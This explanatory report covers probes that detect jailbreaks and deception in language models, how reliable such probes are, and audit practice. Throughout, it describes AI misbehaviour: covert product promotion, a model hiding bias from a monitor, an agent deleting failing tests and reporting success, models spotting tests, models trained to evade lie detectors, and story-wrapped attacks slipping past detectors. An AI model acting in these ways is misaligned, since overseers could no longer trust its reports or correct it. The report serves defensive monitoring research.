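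Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9 to 1.3 per cent. The probe also missed fewer attacks that ran over several turns or appeared in rewritten stories. But false alarms rose from zero to 1.2 per cent on long prompts and from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on ordinary short ones. Training cost 22 times as much because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

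The rolling probe achieved nearly the same result on long prompts without being trained on any. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests but concluded that good generalisation requires varied data as well as a suitable design. They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and found that a probe's design mattered much more than its starting point.

They chose their cut-off by weighting mistakes differently. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a hard negative. They did this partly because attacks are rare in real traffic.

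By this weighted measure, the rolling probe's error was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was clear and sending the other prompts, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although these estimates were highly uncertain.

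The story attacks remained difficult for every detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro made them by hiding each request inside a narrative, and a separate check confirmed that the model's answer was still harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of these attacks, and the rolling probe missed more than two fifths. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

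## What a probe audit can and cannot establish

People can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so Google could measure how often its probes for Gemini were wrong. Researchers who audit a model for deception have less to check their results against, and they may want to make a much larger claim, such as that the model doesn't deceive its users. The table lists six claims people base on probe results, from weakest to strongest.

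| Claim | Test required | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable at this layer | A stated kind of probe beats guessing on held-out examples from new templates or documents | The score falls to chance once near-copies of the training examples leave the test set |
| The network computed it | The probe also beats the same probe on the input and on an untrained network, and has good selectivity | One of these baselines does as well |
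| The probe tracks the concept | The probe stays accurate on examples that separate the concept from the features that usually accompany it | The score follows one of those features instead |
| The network uses the concept | Erasing or adding the concept changes the network's own output more than comparable random changes do | The output stays the same even when nonlinear probes can no longer find the concept |
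| The detector works in deployment | With a cut-off fixed in advance, misses and false alarms stay within set limits on realistic data | Either rate exceeds its limit |
| The model lacks the property | Several methods find nothing in situations that should bring the property out, and the same methods find it in models that have it | One confirmed instance |

In the second row, "computed" means that the network made the concept easier to read than it was in the input.

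The claims get harder to support towards the bottom of the table, but a later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones. A detector can work in deployment even if the network never uses the information the detector reads, as long as that information keeps accompanying the behaviour, just as a smoke alarm works even though smoke does not cause fires. Evidence that the network uses a concept does not show how many false alarms a detector will raise. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

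### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It monitors a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It raises 95 true alarms, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses. Only 0.94 per cent of its 10,094 alarms are true. This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

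precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 honest responses for half of the alarms to be true. Precision would also rise if deception were more common. If 10,000 of the million responses were deceptive, the original detector would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, a precision of 49 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how often a new model deceives, so auditors need to calculate precision for several plausible rates of deception.

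A detector with a precision of 1 per cent can still be useful. The 10,094 responses it flags include 95 deceptive ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would be expected to include one. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a response, but weak evidence that it is deceptive.

A second detector can check the flagged responses. If it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

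### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If a linear probe for deception scores at chance on one layer, an auditor cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception. The model may represent it in a different layer or with a curved boundary that a linear probe cannot find. The labels may also not match the categories the network uses, as "black" and "white" did not in the Othello network.

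Even a perfect detector finds nothing if the behaviour does not occur during the test. If a model deceives in one conversation out of 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations contain no deception. Testing more conversations helps only if they include situations that trigger the behaviour. The model that secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers, for example, behaved normally with free users.

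Auditors can rule out the simplest explanations for a result by testing every layer with several kinds of probe and more than one set of labels. A positive control, which runs the same procedure on a model known to have the property, is more convincing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the model's activations as text did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. If an audit method regularly finds planted goals, its failure to find one in a new model is better evidence that none exists.

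This reasoning assumes that a goal which arises in ordinary training is as easy to find as a planted one. It also assumes that the model has not learned to evade the method. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that such evasion is possible by training a model to do it. If developers use a probe as a training target, it is no longer independent evidence, because the model can learn to satisfy the probe without losing the behaviour.

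### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a detector catches all 100 deceptive responses in a positive control. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for m gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At 95 per cent confidence, the detector could therefore still miss up to about 3 per cent of such responses. With n cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 cases to lower it to 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, auditors would need about 31,500 honest responses with no false alarms to show that a detector flags no more than one honest response in 10,500.

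The cases are often not independent. If the 100 responses come from ten templates, and the detector either catches or misses everything built on a given template, the auditors effectively have ten cases, and the limit on the miss rate is 26 per cent. The limit also applies only to the kind of deception tested. Catching all 100 lies that the model told under instruction puts no limit on the detector's miss rate for lies the model learned to tell in training.

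### Nobody can label deception directly

These calculations require knowing which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Whether a response fits this definition depends on what the model believes and intends, and nobody can observe either directly. Levinstein and Herrmann discussed these problems earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024).

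Some behaviour misleads people unintentionally. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because it wants its owner to think it does, or only because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

They describe a similar ambiguity in a language model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have picked up a habit of criticising applicants of those other nationalities. The summaries alone do not show which, so it's unclear whether a deception detector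 should flag them.

Role-play creates another difficulty. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI researchers or engineers, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. Asking this may make a model more suspicious, so the answers do not show what Gemini had assumed while playing the role.

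Detectors also have trouble with role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

A prompt may even change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and concluded that this probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was being honest when it said that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as the original prompt, which suggests that Gemini was not simply following instructions.

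A common way of labelling lies assumes that a model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Other researchers can easily apply this rule, but if the instructions change the model's belief, the rule will label a sincere reply as a lie. It also doesn't distinguish trying to mislead someone from following an instruction to give a wrong answer.

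### Ways around the label problem

Smith and colleagues consider several alternatives, including trying to detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever the model's intention. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the labels still depend on the model's beliefs.

Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down, and a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect written plans instead of deception. Such labels can also affect comparisons between detectors. In their study of trained lies, Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to verify that their models held the hidden beliefs. A language model that read this reasoning then detected the lies with a balanced accuracy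 of 0.82, while the probes did much worse than on prompted lies. The researchers attribute the language model's strong result partly to this way of verifying beliefs, and conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Researchers can also train a false belief into a model by fine-tuning it on documents that present the belief as true. But this does not always work, especially when the belief is implausible, and checking whether it worked raises the original question.

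Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents. People can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants. They are unsure of both a chatbot's beliefs and its goals, and it only produces text. An agent's actions can contradict what it writes. For example, if an agent reports that all the tests passed, but a log shows that it read the failures and deleted the tests, it is much less likely to have made an honest mistake.

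Even with perfect labels, there may be no common signal for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through moves may play many discovered attacks without an internal feature for them, because each one results from a separate search. The researchers do not think this exact mechanism is very plausible in language models, but the example shows that a consistent pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause.

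Smith and colleagues show that current labels are uncertain, but not that better ones are impossible. They treat a belief as something people can attribute to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, researchers can improve a label by changing the situation and checking whether the model responds as it would if it held the belief. Those who think a belief requires a particular internal structure would also want evidence from the activations.

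### Using probes without settling what a model believes

One reply to the label problem is that a probe can be useful even if nobody knows what the model believes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical safety problems. Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, which could have meant that the model was better aligned or that it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested. They could observe how its behaviour changed without first deciding whether the model "believed" it was in a test.

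The blog post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* replies that this approach only postpones the work of understanding the model. Researchers can build a deception probe without knowing how deception works in the network, but they need much of that knowledge to show that the probe is reliable. If they prompt a model to deceive, the probe may detect signs of the prompting. If they train a model to deceive, they have to show that it behaves as intended for the right reasons. They also need to know how high harmless models score on the probe, which may depend on how those models were trained and on the length, style and language of their responses.

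The post nevertheless supports using probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The author also thinks extensive behavioural tests may be good enough for labelling deception. The disagreement is therefore mainly about claims that nobody can check from the text alone. A company that uses a deception probe to choose responses for review can judge the probe by what the reviewers find, such as false reports about what an agent did. These reviews can't support the claim that a model has no deceptive intentions, because the reviewers can't observe intentions either.

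### Internal monitoring in late 2026

Companies and governments have become more interested in monitoring activations because other methods may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations.

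Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so the label problem applies to them too, although investigators at least have a record of the model's actions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their effectiveness and limits well. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Based on AISI's tests of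 unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

These findings are a good reason to develop activation monitors but don't show that they work. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will also lose one of their best sources of labels for testing probes. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internal mechanisms can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* recommends using its method alongside other checks in an audit.

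### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit report need enough detail to work out which claims the evidence supports. The report should therefore include:

- the exact claim, the written definition of the concept, the version of the model and the auditors' access to it
- who or what labelled the examples, how often the labels disagreed, and how the auditors checked for role-play, obedience and changed beliefs
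- every layer, token position and kind of probe that the auditors tried, including the failures, and how they chose the final probe
- the baseline scores, and the results of any interventions alongside those for random directions
- the number of independent cases from each source, and any situations that the tests did not cover
- the cut-off, the data that the auditors used to set it, the rates of misses and false alarms with their margins of error, and the precision at several rates of deception
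- whether the developer used this probe or a similar one to train the model

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trained a separate lie probe for each of four language models, then tested whether the probes could detect three other types of lie. The test data covered all three types for the Llama model, two for the Mistral and Qwen models, and one for the Gemma model. An average over all four models would hide these gaps, so readers need the results for each model and type of lie.

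AISI's account of models that cheated in its evaluations is a good example of how to report uncertainty. AISI explains that it revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may have missed some cheating, AISI describes its results as lower bounds. Similarly, auditors who confirm three cases of deception should report "at least three", and those who find none should state how common deception could be without their tests detecting it.
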